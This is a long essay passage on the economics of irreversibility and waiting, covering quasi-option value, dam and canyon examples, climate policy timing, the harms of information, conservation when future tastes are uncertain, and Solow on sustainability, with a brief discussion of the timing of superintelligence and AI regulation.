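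These are the first ratios of 2 and above to come from a worked-out theory of waiting, and they depend on several assumptions. The project's value, V, must follow a random path called geometric Brownian motion, in which each percentage change is independent of the ones before and the volatility never changes. The interest and payout rates must stay fixed. The investor can wait as long as she likes, and no rival will take the project from her. Once she has spent the cost, she can recover none of it. She must also be indifferent to the risk or able to offset it by trading other assets. She learns simply by watching V go up and down.

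An oil company can estimate the volatility, σ, from the history of oil prices. Canyons have no market price, so analysts have to guess. A guess of 40% leads to a required ratio of 3.7, compared with 1.4 for a guess of 10%, so someone who already opposes the dam can easily choose a volatility that rules it out.

The margin again reflects an omitted cost. When the gains are twice the investment cost I, an investor who goes ahead pays I and gives up the option to wait, which is worth another I, so her gains equal her full costs.

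### Different things called option value

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher argued that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow freely from finance. In 2005, Mensink and Requate found an error in the argument. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher then conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases.

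Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) distinguishes quasi-option value from Dixit and Pindyck's option value. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being allowed to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never. In the two-period Hells Canyon example, the planner's best result is 105 if she may wait and 100 if she may not. Her Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 5, while her quasi-option value is 25.

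Each value has its own decision rule. Building now is worth 100 − 80 = 20 more than permanent preservation. A planner who uses quasi-option value waits because that value, 25, is greater than 20. A planner who uses the Dixit-Pindyck value waits because that value, 5, is greater than zero. Waiting is the right choice, but an analyst who mistakenly compared the Dixit-Pindyck value with 20 would build the dam.

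Quasi-option value can also mislead on its own, because a delayed project may be worth having even if nobody learns anything. Traeger gives the example of an investment that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chance, when waiting a period reduces all values by 10%. Investing now has an expected gain of 1. Investing later without any news would be worth 0.9, which Traeger calls the simple option value, and the quasi-option value adds 0.45. Waiting is therefore better, since it is worth 1.35, but comparing the quasi-option value alone with the gain from investing now would favor going ahead.

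The 2015 finance paper concludes from such cases that quasi-option value has little practical use. Traeger finds more use for it. He thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value gives a more convenient decision rule, but that quasi-option value, with his addition, shows more clearly what a planner gains by learning and loses by delaying. For anyone who only wants the right decision, the safest method is to calculate the value of building now, of waiting and of never building, and choose the highest.

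The planner at the canyon should pay at most 5 for the biologists' study, even though the quasi-option value is 25. If the study cost 6, waiting for it would bring her 99, which is less than the 100 she would get by building at once.

An older idea, also called option value, does not involve learning. Charles Cicchetti, another member of the Hells Canyon team, developed it with A. Myrick Freeman in 1971. Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit the canyon one day, and the visit would then be worth $40 to her. Her expected benefit is $20, but if she dislikes risk she might pay $23 today for guaranteed access, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The extra $3 is her option value in this older sense. It can also be negative. If she would want to go only in years when she was well off, she might refuse to pay even $20, because she would have to pay the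 fee in lean years too. Unlike this older value, Fisher says, quasi-option value does not depend on people's dislike of risk and cannot be negative.

### A single planner with a long life

In all the models of waiting, the same person decides now and later, and she makes the best use of whatever she has learned. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper explicitly assumes that the planner chooses optimally in the second period, whatever she did in the first. The result also requires the new information to come from time or research rather than from the development itself. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some of the conclusions need modifying when planners can develop part of the land.

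Assuming a single planner obscures the fact that waiting transfers value from earlier people to later ones. In the canyon example, the people of the first period lose 20 by waiting, because they get a canyon worth 30 instead of a dam worth 50. The people of the second period gain 25 on average, because they expect 75 instead of 50. One person who lived through both periods would accept that exchange, but the model adds up the gains and losses in the same way even when they fall on different people.

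The value of waiting also depends on whether anybody acts on the news. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a later government will dam the canyon even after people learn that it is worth 100, because the government has lost the report, owes the builders a favor or has other aims. That mistake would lose 50, and the canyon has a 50% chance of proving valuable. The risk therefore lowers the value of waiting by 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 5, from 105 to 100, the same as the value of building the dam today.

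## When does irreversibility not call for more caution?

The prospect of learning more can favor going ahead, although at Hells Canyon it favors waiting, because a planner who has already built the dam cannot act on the biologists' report.

Gilotte and de Lara (2005), in *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information*, give a general condition for comparing the best first step with and without later information. As De Lara (2018) states it in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, if the information is always worth less after a larger first step, the prospect of learning makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged. This is because a planner who expects information maximizes the same thing as a planner who expects none, plus the value of the information. Adding a term that shrinks as the step grows can't make a larger step more attractive.

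Complete information about the canyon is worth $25 million to a planner who has left it wild and nothing to one who has dammed it, so the condition holds. The condition can fail when people can pay to undo the damage.

### A dam that people can remove

Suppose the planner could remove the dam and restore the canyon for 22, and the chance that the canyon will be worth 100 in the second period is 80% instead of 50%. As before, the dam brings 50 in each period, and the wild canyon is worth 30 in the first.

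| | Build now | Preserve for now |
|---|---|---|
| She will learn nothing | 108 | 110 |
| She will learn the canyon's value | 122.4 | 120 |

If she will not learn the canyon's value, she should preserve it. Building would gain her 20 in the first period, but she would then pay 22 to remove the dam, because the canyon is worth 80 on average and the dam only 50. If she will learn the canyon's value, she should build. She would remove the dam only if the canyon proved valuable, so her expected removal cost would be 0.8 × 22 = 17.6, which is less than the 20 she gains. The information is worth 14.4 to her if she builds first and 10 if she preserves first.

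Mäler (2002) shows in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that the prospect of more information never calls for more development now if development is completely irreversible, total benefit is the sum of the benefits now and later, and each extra unit of development brings less benefit than the last. But if people can restore what they have developed at a fixed price per unit, that prospect can justify either more or less development now. Mäler suggests that this may be why serious scholars have reached opposite conclusions about cutting greenhouse gases.

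He also considers a planner who doesn't know whether a change is reversible. She should develop less than if she knew she could reverse it, and even less as the probability of irreversibility rises. In the example above, a chance of about 11% that nobody could restore the canyon is enough to make waiting better again, even though she expects complete information.

### Epstein's condition

The economist Larry Epstein found a mathematical test in 1980 that covers many of these cases. Let x be the size of the first step, and let p stand for the probabilities the planner will assign to the possible facts when she makes her second decision. J(x, p) is the most she can then expect to get. More learning lowers the best x if

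∂J(x, p)/∂x is concave in p

The expression ∂J/∂x is what a slightly larger first step would add to the future payoff. A planner who now thinks there is a 50% chance that the canyon is valuable may expect to think 80% or 20% after reading a report, and these still average 50%. If ∂J/∂x is concave in this probability, meaning that it curves downward, its average over the two possible beliefs is lower than its value at 50%. The planner then expects to gain less later from a larger first step, so she takes a smaller one. If ∂J/∂x curves upward, she takes a larger one.

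It may also curve in different directions for different beliefs, as it does when restoration has a fixed price, and then the test gives no general answer. It can be hard to tell which case applies because J already includes the best second decision for every possible belief.

### Attitudes to risk

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, solved the problem for a product whose harm builds up, such as asbestos or carbon dioxide. In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and researchers report on its toxicity in between. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to total consumption minus any first-period consumption that has become harmless.

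Better research affects early consumption in two ways. People can put off sacrifices until they know whether they need them, which favors consuming more now. But they will also consume more later if the research is reassuring, which exposes them to more risk. That added risk is a reason to consume less now, just as a household saves more when its income becomes less certain. Economists call this tendency prudence. Gollier and colleagues found that better research reduces early consumption only if prudence is more than twice as strong as absolute risk aversion, the usual measure of how much people dislike a gamble over a fixed sum.

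Under constant relative risk aversion, where people dislike losing a given percentage of their wealth equally however rich they are, the condition depends only on the strength of that aversion, γ. The prospect of better research makes people more cautious now if γ is between 0 and 1, and less cautious if γ is above 1.

The dividing line is at 1 because better research has two opposing effects on the value of leaving resources to later people. Suppose it is as good for them as multiplying their resources by m. Each unit they inherit then yields m times as much, but because they are better off, an extra unit of consumption is worth only m^(−γ) times as much to them. The value of leaving them one more unit therefore changes by a factor of m^(1−γ). If m is 1.2, that value rises by about 10% when γ is 0.5, stays the same when γ is 1, and falls by about 17% when γ is 2.

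In the standard model, γ equals μ in the Ramsey rule. The Green Book sets μ at 1, which is exactly the threshold. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, which is above it, so a planner who used their figure in this model would allow slightly more of the suspect product today because better research was coming.

This result concerns only how the prospect of better research changes the early decision. It doesn't imply that people who dislike risk should care less about toxic products, because γ affects the whole calculation, and a high γ adds to the weight of a disaster that would leave later people poor. Gollier and colleagues also found basically the same answer whether or not people can take back what they have already released. In this model, then, the direction of the effect depends on attitudes to risk, and irreversibility alone does not determine it. De Lara concludes that only a restricted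 class of preferences guarantees more caution for every kind of news.

### When the precaution is irreversible

So far, the planner has given up only interim gains by being cautious. Many precautions also require spending money that nobody can recover. Suppose filters for a factory cost 90 and last for two periods. Without them, the factory's pollution does 20 of damage in the first period and, with equal chance, either 160 or none in the second. Buying the filters now prevents 100 of damage on average, for a net gain of 10. The owner should instead wait until she knows the second-period damage and buy the filters only if she needs them, which gives an expected gain of 0.5 × (160 − 90) = 35.

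With these figures, she should buy the filters at once only if they cost 40 or less, so the required ratio for the precaution is 100 to 40, or 2.5. The same argument that justified a margin in favor of the canyon justifies a larger margin against buying the filters.

The pollution may be irreversible too. Suppose that if it proves harmful, the first period's emissions will also cause 60 of later damage that filters bought later cannot prevent. Buying the filters now then has an expected net gain of 40, compared with 35 for waiting, so the owner should buy them at once, even at a price of 90.

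Pindyck calls the two pressures the "bad news principle" and the "good news principle". If a pollutant stays in the air for a long time, the decision depends on the chance that it will prove worse than expected, because people would then be stuck with it. If the equipment lasts for a long time, the decision depends on the chance that the pollutant will prove less harmful than expected, because people would then be stuck with equipment they didn't need.

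Economists have tried to find out which pressure is stronger for climate policy. Charles Kolstad and, a year later, Alistair and David Ulph showed that Epstein's condition can't be applied directly to a gas that accumulates. In a simple case, being unable to remove the gas from the air affects today's decision only if people might later want emissions below zero. If deep cuts are disproportionately expensive, this inability matters sooner, because cutting a little today avoids much deeper cuts later.

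According to Pindyck's survey of the research up to 2006, most studies that left out catastrophes favored less action early on:

- Kolstad built a two-period model with both long-lasting gases and long-lasting equipment. The result depended on how quickly each wore away and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions.
- In a second study, he added learning to a well-known model of the climate and the economy and ran it for 20 ten-year periods. Only the equipment mattered, because temperatures rose so slowly that people could always reduce emissions a little later on.
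- Pindyck himself modeled a single permanent cut in emissions. Uncertainty raised the threshold for making the cut, because adopting it meant a large unrecoverable cost, while putting it off for a short time added only that period's emissions.

Catastrophes can reverse this conclusion, depending on what causes them. In a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed, disaster strikes at random and reduces welfare to zero forever. If its probability doesn't depend on pollution, people should pollute more, because cutting back won't delay the disaster. If its probability rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel assumed that disaster strikes when pollution reaches an unknown threshold, and they found that a very cautious policy was best. Pindyck objected that the catastrophe studies more or less assumed the catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.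 He concluded that research had not yet shown whether to cut emissions sharply at once or go slowly.

### When only acting brings the information

Planners can study a canyon's plants while leaving it alone, but sometimes the only way to learn is to take the irreversible step. Suppose a region has ten similar valleys, and a dam in each would be worth 45 units. Flooding would do either 100 units of harm in every valley or none in any, with equal chance. A planner who considered each valley separately would expect to lose 5 units on each dam and would build none.

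But if she builds one dam and watches what happens, she can build the other nine if the first does no harm. The expected result is −5 + 0.5 × 9 × 45 = 197.5, so she should build the first dam even though that dam alone loses 5 on average. She should build it whenever a dam is worth more than about 9, even though flooding the first valley would do 50 of harm on average. If the required ratio counts only what happens in that valley, it is about 9/50, or 0.18, for the first dam.

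This argument holds only if the harm appears soon enough to stop the other dams and stays in one valley. A gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere can't be tested this way. Even so, Pindyck reports a finding by David Kelly and Kolstad that the ability to learn can justify higher emissions now, because we learn more about how the climate responds when concentrations are higher. The finding is sound decision theory, but anyone using it to defend higher emissions should first show that cheaper research couldn't supply the same information. Gilotte and de Lara's condition also covers this kind of active learning.

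### When information does harm

A planner deciding alone can always ignore a report, but when many people read the same report, their reactions may do damage. Kirk (2026) argues in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* that more precise information raises the probability of collapse when failure is irreversible.

In Kirk's model, several players depend on a system whose true condition they can't see. They receive signals about it and update their beliefs correctly, and in the limit they all hold the same belief. If the system fails, the failure is permanent and everyone gets nothing from then on. Kirk assumes that when the players are confident enough, they act in ways that carry no immediate risk of failure, but that if their confidence falls below a certain level, they switch abruptly to actions that may destroy the system, as when investors refuse to renew a loan. The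 players choose together in advance how precise the signals will be, and nobody can secretly obtain better ones. Kirk concludes that the system can survive only if they choose signals that are vague to some degree.

For example, suppose depositors leave their money in a bank as long as they think it is at least 50% likely to be sound, and the bank has a 40% chance of surviving a run. If they start out thinking it is 60% likely to be sound and learn nothing more, there is no run and the bank survives. If they will instead learn whether it is sound, there is a 40% chance of bad news and a run, and the bank's chance of surviving falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76%.

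But if the depositors start out at 40%, they will run unless they hear reassuring news. With no news, the bank has a 40% chance of surviving, and complete information raises this to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64%. More information helps in this case, so Kirk's general claim is too strong. The proof assumes that the probability of survival is concave in beliefs on both sides of the trigger, but the argument works only for beliefs that start on the safe side.

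Kirk's worked example, in which two players decide whether to withdraw from a system, also contains an error. As the signals become exact, the probability of a mistaken withdrawal goes to 0, not to 1 as Kirk calculates, because a player in a sound system becomes almost certain to receive a signal too high to trigger withdrawal.

It is still plausible that news can be dangerous in the narrower case where people are only just confident enough to keep something going. This danger also matters for planners who wait for information about a place other people can destroy. A landowner who hears that a survey may find a rare plant and lead to a building ban might clear the land before the biologists arrive. Waiting for the survey is then worth less than the two-period calculation suggests.

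### The price of delay

Waiting can be the worse choice even when it brings complete information and nobody misuses the extra time. If the wild canyon were worth 20 in the first period instead of 30, waiting would bring 95 and building at once would bring 100, so the planner should build at once.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of nearby galaxies if humanity settled them. He concluded that every second of delay in settling them loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would lose nearly all of it. He estimated that reducing the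 risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

If the future lasts a billion years and every year counts equally, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of its value. The result depends heavily on that equal weighting. At an annual discount rate of 3%, a delay of about four months reduces the future's present value by 1%.

The case for more caution also depends on counting people who will exist only if things go well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom sets them aside and asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities in practically every field, to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will die of something unless medicine improves dramatically.

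Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence would give them 1,000. Launching it would lengthen the average life even if there were a 95% chance that it killed everybody, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. Waiting might still be better if the risk is falling. If the risk is 20% today and 0.8% of people die each year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. On these assumptions, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies roughly two years of delay rather than 10 million.

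Bostrom finds that, on many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The paper's conclusions apply only to the interests of people now alive. Someone who gives equal weight to the people who would be born after the launch, and who can't be consulted about it, has little reason to accept a timetable that leaves them out.

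Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), consider a planner who can introduce a technology gradually. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI makes the economy grow faster, but its misuse may cause a disaster. Each part of the economy can adopt it or keep using the old technology, and those that adopt it may be unable to switch back after a disaster. As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up.

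They also find that if the damage would be proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A much simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one industry would gain 1 from using the technology this year, but a disaster would cause it permanent yearly damage that starts at 1 and grows as fast as the technology improves. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of that damage is 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33, if the technology improves by 2% a year, and 1/(0.05 − 0.04) = 100 if it improves by 4%. Using the technology this year is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a disaster is below 3% in the slower case and below 1% in the faster one.

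The required ratio is still 1, because the planner only compares expected gains with expected losses. Private firms, however, compare their own gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if firms don't bear all the damage a disaster would do, they won't adopt the technology at the best pace. They also find that applying the same regulation to every industry helps but is generally not enough.

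## Does not knowing what future people will prefer justify extra conservation?

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, found that not knowing what future people will prefer does not by itself justify extra conservation. They used a mathematical model to test the popular argument that, because people in 2150 may care far more about rainforests or wild rivers than anyone does now, the present generation should leave them more than it otherwise would.

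The argument is about future people's tastes. A resource can also become more valuable as it becomes scarcer, but *Global Environmental Risks* (Chichilnisky and Heal, 1993) points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already allows for that.

### Oil and a change of tastes

Suppose a country has a stock of oil, S, which can shrink but never grow. People use an amount c each year and get utility u(c) from it, with each extra barrel adding less than the last. A planner chooses how much oil to use each year to maximize total utility, discounted at a yearly rate δ. If tastes never change, she uses less each year. In the simplest case, where utility is the logarithm of consumption, she uses a constant share δ of the remaining oil each year, so at a discount rate of 4% she uses 4% of what is left.

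Now suppose that tastes will change once, at a random date T. With probability q, people will get 1 + α times as much utility as before from any amount of oil. With probability 1 − q, they will get only 1 − β times as much. The planner knows q, α, β and how likely the change is at each date, but not when it will come or which way it will go. After T, people use the remaining oil in the way that is best by their new tastes.

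Let W be what the oil left at T would be worth if tastes had stayed the same. The change multiplies W by either 1 + α or 1 − β, so the planner expects the oil to be worth Γ × W, where

Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β)

If q, α and β are all one half, Γ is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The planner then maximizes the same quantity as she would if tastes were certain to stay the same, so her best plan is the same. If α is 1 instead, so that appreciation may double, Γ is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and she should save more oil.

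Chichilnisky and Heal give a two-period version without discounting that makes the amount of extra conservation easy to see. With 100 barrels of oil, logarithmic utility and a Γ of 1, the planner divides the oil equally between the periods. With a Γ of 1.25, she uses 44.4 barrels now and leaves 55.6 for the later period, or 1.25 times as much.

The effect is smaller if the change may be a long way off. *Preservation and exogenous uncertain future preferences* (Ayong Le Kama, 2001) solves the model exactly for cases where the change is equally likely to come in any year. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 4% and a 4% chance of the change each year, a Γ of 1.25 lowers the planner's yearly use from 4% of the remaining oil to about 3.6%.

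An analyst who values later consumption by today's tastes could treat Γ as a required ratio. After the change, a barrel will do on average 1.25 times as much good as she estimates, so using it now must do at least 1.25 times as much good as that estimate. If she includes the expected change in tastes in her estimate, the required ratio returns to 1. Beltratti and colleagues express the same correction as a tax on people who ignore the possible change. In the 100-barrel example, the tax would raise today's price by 12.5%.

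### Why the two possibilities cancel

When Γ is 1, an extra barrel saved for later is equally likely to do 1.5 times or 0.5 times as much good as it would with today's tastes, so on average it does the same amount of good. The chance that later people will value the oil more is a reason to save more, but the equal chance that they will value it less offsets that reason.

This balance holds even if the planner dislikes risk. She would turn down a fair gamble over barrels, because each extra barrel adds less utility than the last, but she averages utility across the different tastes people might have. Beltratti and colleagues describe her as risk averse for any given set of tastes and risk neutral about which tastes people will have.

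The result depends on what a change in taste means. Suppose that later people are equally likely to get 1.5 or 0.5 times as much service out of each barrel, and that utility is −1 divided by the amount of service. An extra barrel then does 1/1.5 or 1/0.5 times as much good as it would without the change, which averages 1.33, so the planner should save more. But the reason to save more is that later people may get less out of each barrel, whereas conservationists argue that our descendants may love nature more.

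### A forest that people value standing

Oil is useful only when people burn it, but people enjoy a forest while it stands. Beltratti and colleagues therefore built another version of the model, in which people get utility from both consumption, u(c), and the remaining stock, v(S). The change at T affects only v.

If tastes never change, the planner clears land until the last hectare is worth as much standing as cleared. Clearing a hectare brings a one-time benefit, while leaving it standing brings v′(S), the value of one more standing hectare, every year. She therefore stops when v′(S) equals the discount rate times the benefit of clearing. People who came to care more about the forest would want a bigger one but could not have it, while people who came to care less would clear more.

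Beltratti and colleagues consider a planner who doesn't know whether future people will value a forest more or less than people do now. They show that she keeps an amount between what those two possible groups would choose. This can be more or less than she would keep if tastes were certain to stay the same, and it is less if there is only a small chance that people will value the forest more.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose clearing a hectare brings 100 once and the discount rate is 4%, so a standing hectare must provide at least 4 a year to be worth keeping. In a forest of n hectares, the last one is worth 400/n a year, so the planner keeps 100 hectares if tastes never change. Now suppose tastes have a 4% chance of changing each year, after which a standing hectare is worth either 1.5 or 0.5 times as much. If people come to care less, they will clear the surplus. They might get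 the full 100 for each hectare, or only 80 because they are clearing a lot of land at once.

| Chance that the change is toward greater appreciation | Hectares kept if surplus land brings 100 | Hectares kept if surplus land brings 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 83 |
| 10% | 105 | 90 |
| 50% | 117 | 109 |

The last hectare is worth keeping if its yearly value, plus 4% of the average gain in its worth when tastes change, is at least 4. At 117 hectares, its yearly value is 3.43. If people come to care more, keeping it forever will be worth 1.5 × 3.43/0.04, or about 129, a gain of 29 over clearing it. If they come to care less, they clear it for 100 and lose nothing. At even odds, the average gain is therefore about 14, and 4% of that is 0.57, which brings the total to 4.

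When surplus land brings only 80, the planner loses 20 on every hectare that later people do not want. At a 10% chance of greater appreciation, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain, so she keeps only 90 hectares. The chance has to reach about 29% before she keeps as much as she would with fixed tastes. Beltratti and colleagues assume that each extra unit people consume in a year adds less utility, so in their model surplus is always worth less than the full price.

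At even odds, the average appreciation of the forest doesn't change in this example, yet the planner keeps 9 or 17 extra hectares. Beltratti and colleagues suspected a result like this. The change in preferences doesn't affect the benefits of consumption, so people who care little about the forest can still benefit from using it up. Beltratti and colleagues compared this to a safe asset, which encourages cautious people to save, but said they could not prove the effect formally.

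### When a taste for nature changes the value of everything else

In the forest model, caring more about trees doesn't affect how much people enjoy consumption. *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences* (Ayong Le Kama and Schubert, 2004) drops that assumption. In its model, environmental quality, E, recovers naturally at a constant rate, and consumption, C, reduces it. Utility depends on C × E^φ, where φ measures how much people care about the environment and may rise or fall in the future.

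If utility is the logarithm of this product, it again splits into two separate parts, ln C + φ ln E. The planner then conserves more if she expects φ to rise on average, and less if she expects it to fall. Suppose φ is 1 today and the discount rate is 4%. With fixed tastes, people should consume 2% of the environment's quality each year. If there is a 4% chance each year of a change in tastes that raises φ to 1.5 on average, they should consume about 1.8%.

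The result is different if people dislike uneven consumption more strongly than a logarithm implies. If utility is −1/(C × E^φ), for example, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/(C² × E^φ). Suppose φ, the strength of people's love of nature, rises from 0.5 to 1. If E is 4, E^φ goes from 2 to 4, and extra consumption is worth half as much as before. If E is 1/4, it is worth twice as much. People who love nature and have plenty of it are already so well off that extra consumption does less for them, while those who have inherited a ruined environment need it more.

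Expecting greener tastes can therefore make the planner more careful in a poor environment and less careful in a good one. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert find that a society with a healthy environment and good prospects for growth may do best to consume a lot before tastes change. If the planner knows when tastes will change, then in a middle range of environmental quality she has no reason for extra caution, however likely tastes are to become greener or less green. If the date is far off, she stays close to the plan she would otherwise have followed until the date approaches.

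I would not rely on these results to justify heavy consumption today. In the formula, a stronger taste for nature makes people better off when E is above 1 and worse off when it is below, but an analyst can't work out what level counts as 1 by studying a real forest or river. To set that level, she has to judge how well off people with one set of tastes are compared with people who have another. The results do show that the possibility that future people will care more about nature than we do isn't enough to determine even whether we should conserve more or less.

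### When unknown tastes do justify a margin

According to the theory of quasi-option value, not knowing what the canyon will be worth can be a good reason to wait. Beltratti and colleagues' result is consistent with this because it rests on a different assumption about what later people can do with what they inherit.

In the oil model, multiplying the utility of every amount by 1.5 doesn't change which plan is best, so people who love oil and people who hardly want it would use up the same stock on the same schedule. Once tastes have changed, knowing which way they went doesn't affect how the remaining oil should be used. A planner who knew in advance would save a different amount, but saving more oil doesn't bring that knowledge sooner or make it more useful. The prospect of learning is therefore no reason to save more.

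In the canyon case, what later people do depends on their tastes. Suppose a wild canyon is worth 30 in the first period and, with equal probability, 45 or 15 in the second. These are the factors of 1.5 and 0.5 from the oil model, so Γ is still 1. A dam would be worth 32 in each period. Building it now yields 64, and preserving the canyon for good yields 60 on average. But if the planner preserves the canyon now, later people can keep it if it is worth 45 to them and build the dam if it is worth 15. The average total is then 30 + 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 32 = 68.5, so she should wait.

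Without the chance to learn, the dam would have to be worth more than 30 in each period to justify building it. With that chance, it has to be worth more than 35, or about 1.17 times the canyon's average value. If tastes could vary more widely, so that the canyon would be worth either 60 or nothing, the dam would have to be worth more than 1.33 times the average, which would still be 30. In this example, uncertainty about tastes does justify extra conservation, and the amount increases with the range of possible tastes.

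So Chichilnisky and Heal go too far when they conclude that an option value requires people to expect the benefits of preservation to rise over time. In the canyon example, the average benefit stays at 30, always below the dam's 32. Their own formula gives the right answer. It adds the loss from preserving the canyon now, −2, to the later gain in the favorable case alone, 0.5 × 13, for a total of 4.5. It leaves out the unfavorable case because people who don't care for the canyon will dam it. The asymmetry arises because the dam is irreversible, even when the possible changes in taste are perfectly balanced.

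A planner who wants to conserve more because future tastes are unknown has to show that later people will use the asset differently depending on their tastes, and that they will gain more from doing so if more of it is left. The second requirement fails in Ayong Le Kama and Schubert's logarithmic case. Greener people there use the environment more slowly, but being able to adjust is worth exactly as much to them whether they inherit a good environment or a bad one, so it is no reason to leave them a better one. Gilotte and de Lara's condition leads to the same answer, because the value of learning in this case does not depend on the size of the first step.

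All these models also assume that the planner's decision does not affect what later people like. Ayong Le Kama's later paper, *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences*, instead makes the chance of a change in tastes depend on how much of the resource remains.

### Why people like to keep their options open

The economist David Kreps developed a general theory of this kind of choice in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considers someone who chooses a set of options today and will pick one of them later, such as a diner who books a restaurant before deciding what to eat.

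Someone who knew what she would want later would value a set of options only for its best one. Kreps studied people who may strictly prefer the combination of two sets to either set alone. For example, a diner who will eat only one dish might still prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only fish or only steak.

Kreps imposed two main conditions. Adding options never makes a set worse. And if adding certain options to a set brings no benefit, adding them to a larger set brings none either. He proved that anyone whose rankings meet these conditions chooses as if she were unsure of her own later tastes and valued each set A at

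V(A) = the sum over possible tastes s of [the highest u_s(a) for any a in A]

Each taste in this sum is one she might turn out to have. With each taste, she would pick her favorite option from the set, and V is the sum of how much she would like those picks.

The canyon example fits this formula if the sum is weighted by probability. A dam leaves the second period with one option, worth 32. A canyon that nobody could ever dam would also leave one option, worth 30 on average. An undammed canyon that people may still dam leaves both options and is worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 32 = 38.5. The quasi-option value is the 6.5 by which this exceeds 32, the value of the better single option. If both kinds of people preferred the dam, the extra option would be worth nothing.

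The theory has one advantage for planners thinking about 2150. According to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001), Kreps later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, planners can sensibly prefer to leave more options without first listing every way tastes might change.

But it's much harder to get a number out of it. Suppose the chance that later people will love the canyon is 25% instead of 50%, but everything matters twice as much to them as the planner thought. Suppose the other kind of people now have a 75% chance, but everything matters only two-thirds as much to them. Each set has the same V as before, so we can't tell from her choices between sets which description is right. Dekel and colleagues got sharper results by giving people a richer range of choices, and they also allowed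 for people who prefer to rule out some options in advance. *Dynamic preference for flexibility* (Sadowski and Krishna, 2014) shows how to identify a person's beliefs about her later tastes uniquely from her choices over time. It also shows that a stronger preference for flexibility goes with more spread-out beliefs, as in the canyon example.

Even with perfect data, these methods would reveal only what the planner believes about future tastes, not whether she is right. Kreps was writing about an individual who will make the later choice herself, so she can reasonably count all her possible later tastes as her own. A planner who counts strangers' possible tastes in the same way is deciding how much each stranger matters.

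### Should we leave particular things or general wealth?

In *Sustainability*, a 1991 lecture, the economist Robert Solow argued, by contrast, that because the present generation doesn't know what later people will like or what technology they will have, it can't owe them any particular thing. It owes them the general capacity to live as well as people do now, and they can decide how to use it. Economist Writing Every Day's *Robert Solow on Sustainability* (2023) describes this as a concern with fairness between the present and the future, which need not involve preserving species or wilderness. In his view, a generation that uses up its copper has met its obligation if it leaves behind enough machines, knowledge and savings.

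For most resources, not knowing what future people will prefer is a good reason to leave them flexibility. If nobody knows whether people in 2150 will want copper, it is better to leave them something they can exchange for copper or for hospitals, because saving the copper would mean guessing that they will want it.

The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a canyon, because wealth is flexible only to the extent that people can turn it into what they want, and they can't buy back a flooded canyon.

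A fund can still be enough if later people would accept money instead. In the canyon example, a dam worth 32 gives the present generation only 2 more than the wild canyon would. Later people lose the chance of having what they like best, a loss of 6.5 on average, so passing on the whole gain would leave them 4.5 short. If the dam were worth 40, the present generation would gain 10 and later people would lose only 2.5 on average. A fund could easily cover that loss if canyon lovers would accept 5 in money for a canyon they valued at 5 more than the dam.

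Beltratti and colleagues say it is unclear how other goods could compensate future generations for the loss of something like Amazonia, and they describe preservation as a kind of insurance. Their models don't really capture this doubt. The forest model adds utility from consumption to utility from the forest, so people can make up for a smaller forest by consuming more. Any argument that some losses are beyond compensation therefore has to come from outside the models.

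Solow (1992), in *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, agreed that it makes sense to preserve certain unique assets, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial, for their own sake. But he thought that people want most natural resources for what they do, and that no generation could or should leave the whole world as it found it.

The disagreement is therefore about which things belong on the list of exceptions. A thing should be on the list if people who turned out to care about it a great deal could not get it back, or get a substitute they would accept, at a price they could afford. This is a better test than uniqueness, because every field and old warehouse is unique in some way. Copper does not belong on the list, since people can recycle it or use aluminum instead. A species does, as does the deepest gorge in North America, because people could not recover or acceptably replace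 either one once the species was extinct or the gorge was under water.

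## Can the preferences of future people be estimated or represented?

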